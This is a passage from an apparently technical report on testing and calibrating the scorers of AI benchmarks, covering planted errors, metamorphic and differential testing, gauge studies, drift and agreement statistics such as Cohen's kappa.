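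If this search finds nothing, OASIs plants errors. In another example, a function returns the larger of a and b, and the assertion requires a result at least as large as both. OASIs changes the function to return −a instead of a. For a = −1 and b = −110, it now returns 1, which satisfies the assertion but is neither number. The developer can repair the assertion by also requiring that the result equal a or b. OASIs counts a planted error only if it changes some variable's value at the assertion, which excludes equivalent mutants. The cycle repeats until neither search finds anything, typically after one to three rounds.

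Jahangirova and colleagues report in their later validation study that the average mutation score rose from 50.1% to 98.4%. Code without any assertions gained about 86 points, and code with hand-written ones gained about 20. Some of this gain is built in, because the process continues until OASIs can't find another planted error that the assertions miss. The paper's first author also made the repairs herself. When 29 other participants tried to improve assertions, only 33% of the results were fully correct with the tool, compared with 21% without it, so showing people a defect evidently helps.

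### Attempts whose status is known in advance

AI scorers often judge something larger than a return value, such as a patched repository, a folder of reports, or the database as a customer-service agent left it. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested official benchmark scorers on tasks like these in *Veritas*. They mainly wanted AI agents to write new scorers, but first needed to know which official verdicts they could compare the new ones with.

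For each task, they assembled attempts with an intended verdict. The reference solution must pass. An empty attempt, in which the agent does nothing, must fail, and so must a near miss, such as the reference with one step removed or one value slightly changed. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, they added harmless variants that must pass, such as the reference plus an unnecessary look-up. For tasks that produce files, they corrupted the reference output by multiplying a number by 1.1, removing a record or emptying the file.

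Zhang and colleagues set five gates because an intended verdict can be wrong and a set of attempts can be too uniform to be informative.

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| G1 | The scorer accepts the reference solution |
| G2 | The scorer accepts some attempts and rejects others |
| G3 | If the tester deletes one check from the scorer, at least one attempt exposes the deletion |
| G4 | A person examines every verdict that differs from the intended one and decides whether the attempt or the scorer is at fault |
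| G5 | Three repeated runs give the same verdicts |

G3 is mutation testing turned round. The tester damages the scorer to find out whether the attempts are varied enough to show it.

### The leap-year task at the five gates

Suppose the attempts for the leap-year task are the correct patch, an empty patch, which leaves the reported bug in place, and the correct patch with its 400-year clause removed. The scorer tests 2023, 2024, 1900 and −4, as before.

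The correct patch passes, which satisfies G1. The empty patch fails because the function still returns true for 1900. The scorer therefore accepts some attempts and rejects others, as G2 requires.

For G3, the tester deletes one test at a time. Without the 1900 test, the empty patch passes, which exposes the deletion. Without the 2024 test, all three verdicts stay the same, so these attempts would not reveal that the test was missing. The tester needs another attempt, such as a function that returns true only for multiples of 400. It fails only the 2024 test and passes once that test is deleted. The tests for 2023 and −4 also each need an attempt that fails only that test.

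In G4, the patch without the 400-year clause passes when it should fail. A person who checks the calendar rule confirms that the patch is wrong, so the scorer is at fault and needs a test for the year 2000. A check like this can also show that the tester is at fault. If the tester had submitted the version with 25 in place of 100 as a near miss, the scorer would have been right to pass it.

For G5, the tester runs everything three times. Tests with fixed inputs should return the same verdicts each time, but a test with a time limit might not if the machine is busy.

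Zhang and colleagues did this for 140 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using the reference patch, an empty patch and, where they could build one, the reference patch with one of its added lines removed. Two tasks failed G5 because their verdicts changed between runs. The other 138 passed, although OpenAI found dozens of flawed tasks in the same benchmark. The gates could not detect tests that accept only one particular implementation, because none of the three attempts is a correct solution written in a different way. Zhang and colleagues call their certification necessary but not sufficient.

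### Defects that the gates exposed

In τ²-bench, the scorers for 57 of 146 airline and banking tasks couldn't reliably tell correct attempts from incorrect ones. In 33 of these tasks, the scorer rejected an attempt that did nothing but accepted at least one near miss, and it rejected 53% of a task's near misses on average. In the other 24, the reference solution doesn't change the database, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison, and 23 of these tasks have no other check. Zhu and colleagues had found the same flaw in the original τ-bench.

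The table also includes results for other benchmarks. DeepSWE contains long programming tasks, MCP-Atlas contains questions that an agent answers with external tools, and Agents' Last Exam contains professional tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Defects confirmed by running an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 146 | 57 accept a near miss or an empty attempt |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 give full marks to the reference patch with one block of changes removed |
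| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 accept a wrong attempt or reject a correct one |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 change their verdict on identical input; 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 accept a defective output |

In one task from Agents' Last Exam, the scorer compares five totals but doesn't check which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks even if every transaction is assigned to "unknown customer".

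MCP-Atlas uses one LLM judge for all its tasks, so a weakness in the judge affects every score. The judge's instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, but it failed values that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed values that were 6% off on 40. It also changed its verdict on 72 tasks (14%) when nothing else had changed, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. This complicates the other results, because some of the 47 paraphrases it rejected may have failed by chance and not because of their wording.

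Many of the altered versions were equivalent mutants, meaning they were still correct. On Terminal-Bench, Zhang and colleagues made 133 altered versions of the reference run or its output, and the official tests accepted 44. Of those 44, 34 still met every requirement of the task, often because the alteration had removed only a printed message or a redundant check. If the 89 rejected versions were all wrong, the tests accepted 10 of 99 wrong versions, so b was about 10%, not the 33% obtained by counting all 133 versions as wrong. On DeepSWE, removing a single line instead of a block left the score at full marks on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of them the line was a comment or documentation.

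Most of the official scorers' defects made them too lenient, whereas scorers that AI agents wrote from the task description alone tended to be too strict. On Terminal-Bench, such scorers from the Veritas system rejected 97% of empty attempts but accepted only 45% of reference solutions, with a missing verdict counted as an error. Testing them only with wrong attempts would not have revealed that they were too strict.

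Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, report the opposite pattern at the data company Scale AI. They used coding models to generate 603 scoring programs for office tasks, and all 603 gave the reference answer full marks. Then they corrupted the most important number in the deliverables of 38 tasks. None of the 38 scorers failed the corrupted document. Twenty-five gave it a perfect score. The other 13 marked the number wrong, but averaged that mark with so many others that the total fell by at most 10.7%. These are the company's own figures for its own product. One possible reason for the difference is that Scale AI had checked its scorers against the reference answer, while the agents in the Veritas experiments never saw one. Checking only that the reference answer passes tends to make a scorer lenient.

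Known answers can also reveal faults in the harness. An LLM judge at Scale AI gave a perfect reference memo only 0.5 because the program that extracted the text had left out the charts. When the judge also received the charts, it gave the memo 0.98.

### Changing the input when nobody knows the right answer

All of these methods need at least one solution known to be correct. Without one, testers can still check whether a scorer's verdicts are consistent with each other. They can do this with a *metamorphic relation*, which states how the output must respond to a particular change in the input. For example, the results for e^x and e^−x must multiply to 1. For a scorer, the relation may require the verdict to stay the same or to move in a known direction.

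Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 tests of this kind on three language models, using 36 relations. One of the simplest is that paraphrasing the input should leave the output unchanged. On average the models violated a relation in 18% of tests, and in up to 80% for individual relations, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an article from the same research group. The models, which include GPT-4, are old, and they were doing general language tasks rather than judging other work. According to the article, violations are also harder to fix than failures in ordinary software, because the cause may lie somewhere in a model's billions of parameters rather than in a line of code.

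The SWE-bench task with the hidden function name is an example for code. Suppose a patch passes, and a tester then renames the function get_annotation throughout the program. The program behaves exactly as before, so the verdict should not change, but the tests would now fail because they import the function by its old name. The tester can conclude that one of the two verdicts is wrong without knowing whether the patch solves the task.

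For LLM judges, the right relation depends on what the judge is supposed to measure. Adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision and may raise one for coverage. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) therefore have an AI agent read the judge's instructions and derive suitable relations. In one example, a toxicity judge scores a neutral summary of a neighbourhood energy programme. The agent then adds a sentence that belittles the residents' association without swearing, comparing it to a daycare room that needs large print and pictures. The toxicity score must not fall by more than a small allowance for random variation.

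That is a weak requirement, because a judge that missed the insult and gave both texts the same score would meet it. Requiring the score to rise by some minimum would catch such a judge. A scorer that accepts everything satisfies every relation under which the verdict must stay the same, so testers also need relations under which it must change.

Ludwick and Hsiao obtained 77 groups of valid tests for five judges, and 31 of the groups revealed at least one violation, with violations found in all five judges. A single violation among up to ten cases was enough for a group to count, so 31 out of 77 is not an error rate. A panel of three GPT-5.2 runs, with no human reviewers, decided which tests were valid, so some of the violations may be faults in the tests. There is some evidence that the tests measure judge quality. For 11 models judging whether summaries are faithful to their source, the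 ranking by share of tests passed agreed well with a ranking based on human labels (Spearman's ρ = 0.85), while the ranking from an older set of fixed tests showed almost no agreement (ρ = 0.10).

### Two solutions that both pass but behave differently

*Differential testing* compares the results of two solutions on the same input. If both solutions pass a scorer's tests but give different results on a new input, at least one is wrong on that input and the tests missed the error, unless the task allows either result.

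Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, applied this to SWE-bench and counted 26 weakly tested tasks, a figure that later audits cite. They collected AI agents' patches that had passed and used GPT-4o to write more tests, at about $1.60 per task. They ran the new tests on both the agent's patch and the original developers' patch. When the results differed, two of the researchers examined the case.

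In one task, a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn must be changed to handle missing data in x and y. The benchmark's test covers only data in which both have missing values. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that removes the missing values from x and y separately, then stops with an error if the two no longer have the same length. The patch passed the benchmark's test but failed a new test in which only x had missing values. The developers' patch handled that case.

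On the 26 weakly tested tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 92 of 584 passing patches (16%) were wrong. On 23 such tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection, 170 of 599 were wrong (28%). Yu and colleagues found that the harness also caused wrong passes, because its test-log parser misread entries that ran over several lines. Correcting the parser revealed 79 wrongly passed patches in Verified and 64 in Lite. Some patches were affected by both problems, so the combined totals were 169 and 176. The corrections lowered the leading agent's score on the December 2024 Verified leaderboard from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying it with the runner-up for first place.

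These are minimum figures. The method needs at least one passing patch to compare, so it could not examine tasks that no agent had solved. It also misses mistakes that both solutions make, and even independently written programs tend to share some errors.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose a scorer catches all of n planted errors. If it accepts a share b of such errors, it catches any one of them with probability 1 − b. It catches all n with probability (1 − b)^n, provided that the errors are independent. A tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, every value of b that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The limit is the b for which

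(1 − b)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − b) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small b, ln(1 − b) is close to −b, so the limit is

b ≈ 3/n

If a scorer catches all of 60 planted errors, b, the rate at which it misses errors, is below about 5%. If it catches all of 3,000, b is below 0.1%. A single miss among n planted errors raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, or 8% for 60 errors. The same calculation works for wrong rejections. If a scorer accepts 60 out of 60 correct solutions, a, the rate at which it accepts correct solutions, is above about 95%.

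Many scorers are never tested on as many as sixty planted errors, but a limit of 5% is not very strict. For the system that got a tenth of its attempts right, b had to be about 0.5% for 95% of the passes to be correct. Showing that b is that low takes 600 planted errors without a miss.

The limit also applies only to errors like those planted. The tests of SWE-bench Verified rejected all of the roughly 130 near misses in the certified tasks, which puts b below 2.3% for patches that lack one line. That is little evidence about errors like the one in the IBM agent's patch, which handled the data in the wrong way. The difference between planted and real errors may grow as systems improve. A verifier whose b rises when a stronger model writes the answers, like the one that Gupta and Joshi cite, would need a new set of planted errors for each generation of models.

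### A checker that missed most of its planted errors

Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, tested the simulated tools that agents use in many benchmarks, such as one that books a flight. The scorer relies on what these tools did, but most audits assume that this part of the harness works. They turned each tool's documentation into a list of checkable requirements, called a contract. A program then called the tool and compared the data before and after the call. They also tested the checker itself.

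In τ²-bench, the documentation for adding mobile data requires the phone line to be active, but the code for that check is commented out. A call for a suspended line added 40 GB and billed the customer $80. To see whether this could affect scores, Bellibatlu and colleagues took the reference actions for 1,120 tasks, suspended the line before the purchase and reactivated it afterwards. The official scorer gave all 1,120 sequences full marks, then failed all of them after the researchers repaired the tool. None of the ten reference solutions they replayed encountered a defect of this sort, so the experiment doesn't show how often real agents encounter one.

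They then planted errors in tools from the benchmarks to test their program. Of the 44 errors for which it returned a usable verdict, it found 11 and missed 33. In 29 of the 33 misses, the contract contained a relevant requirement, but none of the trial calls produced a difference in behaviour. Some of those 29 errors may be equivalent mutants, which never change a tool's behaviour. For the rest, the trial calls never reached the fault. In a small artificial domain, the program missed 225 of the 229 planted errors that they knew changed the tools' behaviour.

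They also planted 465 errors in τ²-bench telephone tools that had shown no defect. None of the errors had a visible effect, because the trial calls used placeholder data that the tools rejected. A report of "no misses" would have been true but uninformative. The n in 3/n therefore has to count only errors that took effect, and it has to allow for errors that resemble one another. Bellibatlu and colleagues treated 21 planted errors of one type, several of which were in the same tool, as about 15 independent errors.

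False alarms seemed to be less of a problem among the planted errors. All 25 that the program flagged were genuine, and by the 3/n rule at most 12% of such flags should be false. But the program also flagged two of five harmless cases that Bellibatlu and colleagues had prepared to look like defects. In one, a call set a passenger's baggage count to the value it already had. Because the data didn't change, the program reported that the tool ignored its input.

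Bellibatlu and colleagues examined all 25 tools that change data in the AgentDojo benchmark and confirmed by reading the code that 5 don't do what their documentation promises. The program they used found nothing wrong with 17 others. Because it misses most planted errors, they treat the 5 as a minimum and don't claim that the 17 are sound.

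## Repeatability, resolution and drift of a scorer

A scorer can give different verdicts on identical input, as the LLM judge in MCP-Atlas did on 14% of tasks. Planted errors show whether a scorer's verdict is right, but testers usually assume that it would give the same verdict again. Scales and gauges have the same problem, so engineers test the instrument separately from the objects it measures. Most of their methods also work for scorers.

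### Terms from measurement science

The current edition of the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (JCGM, 2012) gives the standard definitions of measurement terms. It defines the *measurand* as the quantity that someone intends to measure. Suppose an LLM judge marks summaries from 0 to 100. If the measurand is the share of a summary's statements that the source text supports, the judge shouldn't deduct marks for clumsy style. If the instructions only specify "quality", it is unclear whether it should.

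*Trueness* is how close the average of many repeated measurements comes to a reference value, and *precision* is how close the repeats are to each other. Suppose experts agree that a summary deserves 70. A judge that scores it 78, 79, 78, 79 and 78 is precise but about 8 points too high, while one that scores it 55, 85, 62, 78 and 70 is right on average but imprecise. Averaging more repeats helps with the second judge but doesn't remove the first judge's bias, which needs a correction.

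*Repeatability* is precision when the judge model, instructions and harness stay the same and little time passes. *Reproducibility* is precision when the scorer, the harness or the laboratory changes. A unit test with fixed inputs is usually almost perfectly repeatable, but another team's tests for the same task may pass different patches.

*Resolution* is the smallest change in the quantity being measured that noticeably changes the reading. A judge with a 100-point scale that only gives 70, 75, 80 or 85 has a resolution of about 5 points. *Drift* is a change in the readings over time caused by a change in the instrument, such as a provider updating the model behind a judge.

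### Calibration and traceability

IAS (2022), which accredits calibration laboratories, uses a two-step definition of *calibration*. The laboratory first relates an instrument's readings to known values from measurement standards, including the uncertainty of both, and then uses this relation to convert later readings into results. To calibrate the generous judge, an evaluator would have it score many summaries with agreed marks and, if its error is the same across the scale, subtract 8 points from later scores.

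A result is *traceable* if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference, with each link adding some uncertainty. For example, an inspector checks a grocer's scale with test weights, a laboratory checks the weights against a better standard, and the chain continues to the definition of the kilogram. For a benchmark, the chain would run from the published score to the LLM judge, then to expert marks on a sample, and then to a written definition of the measurand, with the error at every link measured and documented.

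The leap-year tests come close to this, since their chain leads back to the calendar rule. For "helpful" or "well written", the chain ends with the people who did the marking, and there is no reference standard like the kilogram to check their marks against.

### A gauge study, step by step

Manufacturers use a *gauge repeatability and reproducibility study* to find out how much of the variation in their measurements comes from the instrument. An evaluator can do the same with a scorer:

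1. Collect output from, say, ten systems that cover the expected range of quality, and save it. If the systems produced new output for each round, their own variation would mix with the scorer's.
2. Choose three scorers, such as three judge models with the same instructions. Have each score everything three times, in random order and without cached replies. This gives 90 scores.
3. Calculate how much the scores vary between repeats, between scorers and between systems. An average still contains some repeat noise, so subtract that.

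The measure of variation is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose the study gives these results.

| Scores compared | Variance observed | Repeat noise in the averages | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats by one scorer on the same work | 3 | none to subtract | 3 |
| Averages of the three scorers (30 scores each) | 1.1 | 3/30 = 0.1 | 1 |
| Averages of the ten systems (9 scores each) | 16.33 | 3/9 = 0.33 | 16 |

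The scorer's own variance is 3 + 1 = 4, and the total is 16 + 4 = 20, so the scorer contributes 20% of the variance. Reports often give the share of the spread instead, which uses standard deviations (the square roots of the variances). That share is √4/√20, or 45%, so a reader needs to know which figure a report uses. Shares of the spread don't add up to 100%. Here the systems' share is √16/√20, or 89%, on top of the scorer's 45%.

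The study also estimates how many classes of system the scorer can tell apart:

number of classes = 1.41 × (spread between systems / spread from the scorer) = 1.41 × 4/2 = 2.8

The factor of 1.41 comes from dividing the range of the systems, taken as six standard deviations (24 points), into bands wide enough to hold about 97% of a system's scores (8.5 points). Rounding down, as is usual, leaves two classes. This scorer can separate strong systems from weak ones but can't reliably rank ten systems.

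*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) gives 1.96 × √(2 × error variance) as the smallest difference between two systems that an evaluation can detect. If a different scorer marked each system, the error variance is 4 and the smallest detectable difference is 5.5 points. If the same scorer marked both, the scorer's general leniency cancels out, which lowers the error variance to 3 and the smallest detectable difference to 4.8 points.

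Scoring everything three times and averaging cuts the repeat variance from 3 to 1. The scorer's share of the spread then falls to 33%, and the scorer can separate four classes. Even with unlimited repeats, the between-scorer variance of 1 would remain, and the scorer's share would still be 24%. That 1 is a very rough estimate. With only three scorers, and assuming normally distributed differences, the 95% interval for the observed 1.1 runs from 0.3 to 43.

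### Where the usual limits come from

Engineers usually quote the limits in a manual on measurement systems from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an association of American car makers and their suppliers. An instrument that contributes less than 10% of the spread is generally acceptable. Between 10% and 30% it may be acceptable, depending on its use and cost, and above 30% it needs improvement. In terms of variance, these limits are 1% and 9%. The instrument should also separate at least five classes. The example scorer, at 45% and two classes, fails both requirements and still fails them with three repeats.

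These limits are rules of thumb from car manufacturing and aren't based on a theory of how much error a decision can tolerate. The manual warns against using them as the only criterion. A scorer that fails them may still be good enough to choose between two systems that are 20 points apart.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) instead uses a limit from analytical chemistry and clinical epidemiology, under which the standard deviation should be less than 10% of the mean. At least 75% of the assessments then lie within 20% of the mean, whatever their distribution. If the example scorer's average mark is 70, its standard deviation of 2 is about 3% of the mean, so it passes. But the AIAG comparison is more relevant for a leaderboard, because a ranking depends on the differences between scores, while this limit compares the noise with their size.

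### Repeat scoring with LLM judges

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for the German public sector and tests its judge in a similar way. GPT-4o Mini scored 200 items per task ten times each. The scores varied even with a fixed random seed and a temperature of zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of an item's ten scores averaged between 0.043 and 0.054, depending on the criterion.

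Three different judge models disagreed much more than repeated runs of one judge did, with standard deviations from 0.100 to 0.221. Dalerci and colleagues say the variance between judges is 2–4 times the variance within one judge, but that is the ratio of the standard deviations, and the variance is actually about 5–17 times as large. They ran the repeats with only one of the three judges, so this isn't a full gauge study, but replacing the judge evidently changes the scores far more here than running it again.

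The study also reports Krippendorff's α, which measures agreement corrected for chance. Without that correction, two judges that each pass 90% of the work at random would appear to agree 82% of the time. An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three judges' α ranged from 0.42 to 0.68 across criteria, and only one criterion exceeded the conventional minimum of 0.67. They disagreed partly because some were more generous than others, but they also ranked the items differently. Two of them in effect measured different things when scoring faithfulness (whether the source supports an answer). GPT-4o Mini rejected answers unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, whereas Llama 3.3 70B accepted reasonable inferences.

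The resolution of the whole benchmark is also limited. In question answering, 15 of the other 38 models were statistically indistinguishable from the best one. The intervals used for this comparison account for the choice of items but not for variation between judges.

Adding items makes such intervals narrower, but only up to a point. In the standard formula, the error variance when comparing systems is

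σ²(system × item)/I + σ²(system × judge)/J + σ²(remainder)/(I × J)

for I items and J judges. The second term is there because a judge may favour particular systems, and it does not shrink as I grows. *Ask Which, Not How Good* is about this ceiling. If the second variance is 1 and there is one judge, differences below 2.8 points remain undetectable with any number of items. The paper also explains why it scores everything three times. With a single run, nobody can tell whether a judge's odd score for one answer is a stable reaction to that answer or chance, so the noise floor is unknown.

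### Whether to trust a single verdict

An average over hundreds of items can be fairly accurate even if many individual verdicts are wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, examined individual verdicts from panels of 5 to 17 LLM judges on five benchmarks. The majority vote was wrong on 19% to 37% of items. It was wrong on 34% for Chatbot Arena, where the right answer is a person's preference between two replies, so some of those errors are probably differences of taste.

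Agreement within the panel was no guarantee. On one Chatbot Arena item, all the judges voted for the wrong reply, but their preferences were among the most sensitive to the order in which the replies appeared. Ba and colleagues use this kind of instability to estimate which verdicts are risky without knowing the right answers. They adapt the idea of a gauge study and split the log-odds of judge j preferring the first of two answers on item i, under condition c, into

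a_j q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + noise

Here q_i is the panel's underlying preference, a_j is how strongly the judge follows it, and b_j is the judge's general leaning. The two terms before the noise are the effects of a change in conditions, such as swapping the answers or using a stricter rubric. δ_c is the effect on the whole panel, and κ_jc is the effect on this judge in particular. A verdict gets a high risk score if the panel's preference is weak, if individual judges differ from what the others predict, or if changed conditions shift the result.

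When Ba and colleagues kept only the lowest-risk half of the verdicts, the average error fell from 27% to 15%. The best of four simpler methods reduced it to 17%. The risk score is useful for deciding which items a person should review, but about one in seven of the verdicts accepted without review would still be wrong.

### Flaky tests and differences between harnesses

Conventional tests have repeatability problems too. Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, often because it depends on timing, on a network or on the order in which tests run. John Micco of Google wrote in 2016 that almost 16% of the company's tests were flaky to some degree. Only about 1.5% of test runs gave a flaky result, but 84% of the changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test. Small failure rates also add up within a task. If a task has 100 tests and each wrongly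 fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, a correct patch fails at least one of them in 63% of runs.

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) describes the best-known failure of reproducibility between evaluation harnesses, from 2023. The same LLaMA-65B model scored 63.7% on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU with one harness and 48.8% with another. The paper attributes the 14.9-point gap to differences in the prompt templates and in how the harnesses extracted answers. Different prompts can change the model's answers, so the gap can't be attributed to the scorer alone.

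Masters and colleagues isolated the effect of the scoring rules by rescoring saved outputs under different rules. This moved scores by up to 20.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on τ-bench. On MLE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks, the pass rate was 34.2% under one definition of success and 13.3% under another. Changing the definition changes the measurand, the quantity being measured, so repeated scoring cannot show which definition is right.

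They also inspected 50 widely used code repositories for training and evaluation, and none reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs next to the main score. Some counted these runs as ordinary failures, while others dropped them, which changes the denominator. Two laboratories can therefore publish different scores for identical behaviour, and a reader can't tell why.

### Detecting drift

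A gauge study describes the scorer only at the time of the study. A laboratory can check a scale for later changes by weighing an object of known weight every morning. An evaluator can check a scorer the same way, by saving a set of good and bad work and scoring it again before each evaluation. If the average score moves by more than the repeat noise can explain, the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

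LLM judges need this check because providers regularly replace models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats a model update as a change of instrument. Its eight judges include four successive releases of MiniMax-M2 and four sizes of Qwen3, which allows a comparison between the effects of updates and size. Evaluators can't assume that a judge is stable even when there is no known update, as *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) found with LLM judges on shared endpoints.

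### Whether there is a quantity to measure

Repeatability, resolution and drift are concepts from metrology, which assumes that the quantity being measured is well defined. JCGM notes that a measurement presupposes a description of the quantity that suits the intended use. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach argued in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021) that many things computer scientists try to measure are constructs that can't be observed directly. Researchers infer them from things they can observe, using assumptions that may be wrong or contested. "Quality" and "capability" seem to be such constructs. If people disagree about what quality is, trueness has no clear meaning because there is no reference value to compare scores with.

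JCGM's vocabulary doesn't apply "measurement" to properties without a magnitude, such as colour. Correctness is arguably such a property, though counting correct answers is measurement. A rating from 1 to 5 resembles JCGM's example of abdominal pain on a scale from zero to five, where the values have an order but the differences between them have no meaning. A gauge study on such ratings therefore assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

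Metrologists are working on part of this. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* treats properties without magnitude more fully, according to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026). The minutes also record that participants in a workshop on AI saw a need for terminology shared by metrology and AI. The draft went to a ballot in April 2026.

Measuring repeatability doesn't require an agreed definition of quality, because an evaluator only has to score the same work twice. If the two scores differ widely, the scorer is a poor measure of anything. A score's reliability is the share of its variance that isn't noise, and in classical test theory the score's correlation with any other quantity can't exceed the square root of that reliability. The example scorer has a reliability of 16/20, so its correlation with any other quantity can't exceed 0.89.

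High repeatability is much weaker evidence about a scorer, since a program that scored summaries by counting their words would be perfectly repeatable. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, makes the same point about agreement between judges. If a simulated customer behaves unlike real ones, judges may agree perfectly about conversations that are poor evidence of real use. He found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents reported no chance-corrected agreement statistic, though he chose the papers to illustrate different failings. A fixed rule with no second scorer has no such statistic to report, and repeated runs of it will agree perfectly even if the rule is wrong.

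The reply therefore seems right, but it doesn't justify calling a score an accurate measurement of quality. It does justify studying repeatability and drift, and comparing scorers, which can reveal that a definition is too vague, as with faithfulness in MÖVE.

### What official guidance asks for

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued *Best Practice*, its guidance for outside evaluators. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. It asks evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample, and check the scorer for bias and calibration. They should also use the same scorer and criteria for every model they compare, label each version of an evaluation, record all settings and keep the judge's logs.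 The network suggests using several judges and calculating their agreement, and warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero.

The guidance draws three design principles from NIST AI 800-2, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology document on automated evaluation. They are comparable results, test conditions close to real use, and cost control. The guidance also refers evaluators to NIST for more detail on trials and scoring settings.

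The Network recommends several trials per item but doesn't explicitly ask evaluators to score the same output more than once. The model usually writes a new answer in each trial, so the variation between trials combines the model's inconsistency with the scorer's. If an item's scores have a variance of 10 and the scorer's repeat variance is 3, the model accounts for the other 7, but the trials alone show only the total. Evaluators can estimate the scorer's variance by rescoring the outputs that the Network already asks them to save, without rerunning the model.

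## Comparing a scorer with human labels and correcting its results

A gauge study measures how much a scorer's results vary, but even a highly repeatable scorer can give scores that are 8 points too high. To measure that error, an evaluator has people label a sample of the work and compares their labels with the scorer's verdicts. The evaluator can then use the comparison to correct the average score, within limits.

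### Drawing the labelled sample

The sample that people label has to be drawn at random from the work being scored. Planted errors may differ from the errors a system makes, and a sample that includes only work the scorer rejected can't reveal wrong acceptances. The labellers shouldn't know which system produced the work or see the scorer's verdict, because they may defer to that verdict.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends using items outside the labelled sample to adjust the judge's instructions, because a judge tuned on that sample will look better there than elsewhere. When an evaluator compares several systems on the same tasks, people should label the same tasks for every system. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 labels per system.

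Suppose people label 200 answers from each of two systems, and one LLM judge has passed or failed all of them.

| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Humans accept, judge accepts | 116 | 172 |
| Humans accept, judge rejects | 8 | 8 |
| Humans reject, judge accepts | 26 | 14 |
| Humans reject, judge rejects | 50 | 6 |
| Correct according to humans | 62% | 90% |
| Agreement | 83% | 89% |

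If the human labels are right, these counts are enough to describe the judge. Here a is the share of correct work it accepts, and b is the share of wrong work it accepts. For the weaker system, a is 116/124, or 0.94, and b is 26/76, or 0.34. For the stronger system, a is 0.96 and b is 0.70.

### Cohen's κ

The judge agrees with the humans more often on the stronger system, although it accepts 14 of that system's 20 wrong answers. Agreement is high mainly because most of the answers are correct and the judge passes nearly everything. Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic in 1960 that allows for this:

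κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if they judged independently, each with its own pass rate. For the stronger system, the humans accept 90% of the answers and the judge accepts 93%. Independent raters would both accept 0.90 × 0.93 = 83.7% of the answers and both reject 0.10 × 0.07 = 0.7%, so they would agree on 84.4%. With observed agreement of 89%, κ = (0.89 − 0.844)/(1 − 0.844) = 0.29, compared with 0.62 for the weaker system.

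κ has its own weakness, which is that it depends on how much of the work is correct. A scorer with a = 0.90 and b = 0.05 has a κ of 0.85 when half of the work is correct and 0.25 when 1% is, even though raw agreement rises from 92.5% to 95%. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, therefore recommend choosing judges by Youden's J, which is a − b and doesn't depend on the share of correct work. J is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong work equally often.

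Researchers often call a κ above 0.61 "substantial", following a scale by Landis and Koch. Caban objects that the scale comes from behavioural science and has no special authority for AI evaluation. He also points out that Cohen's κ only applies when the same two raters score every item, so it can't be used with rotating panels of judges.

### Why agreement doesn't show how wrong an average is

If a judge agrees with humans on 90 of 100 answers, its pass rate can be 10 points too high if it wrongly accepted the other ten, 10 points too low if it wrongly rejected them, or exactly right if it made five errors of each kind. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, with an agreement rate of r, the average score can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. A ranking is therefore guaranteed to be correct only for systems whose true scores differ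 by more than 2(1 − r). For leading models a point or two apart, that requires agreement above 99% on every model.

The errors can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers are used as the key. System A gets those 80 right plus 5 more, and system B gets them right plus 15 more. On the 20 questions the judge got wrong, a system matches the key only when it is also wrong. A therefore scores 80 + 15 = 95 and B scores 80 + 5 = 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95.

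This example assumes that the better systems know everything the judge knows, which is rarely quite true. In a more realistic test, Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, to label answers from the ten leading models on that benchmark. The ranking changed a great deal, though it wasn't fully reversed.

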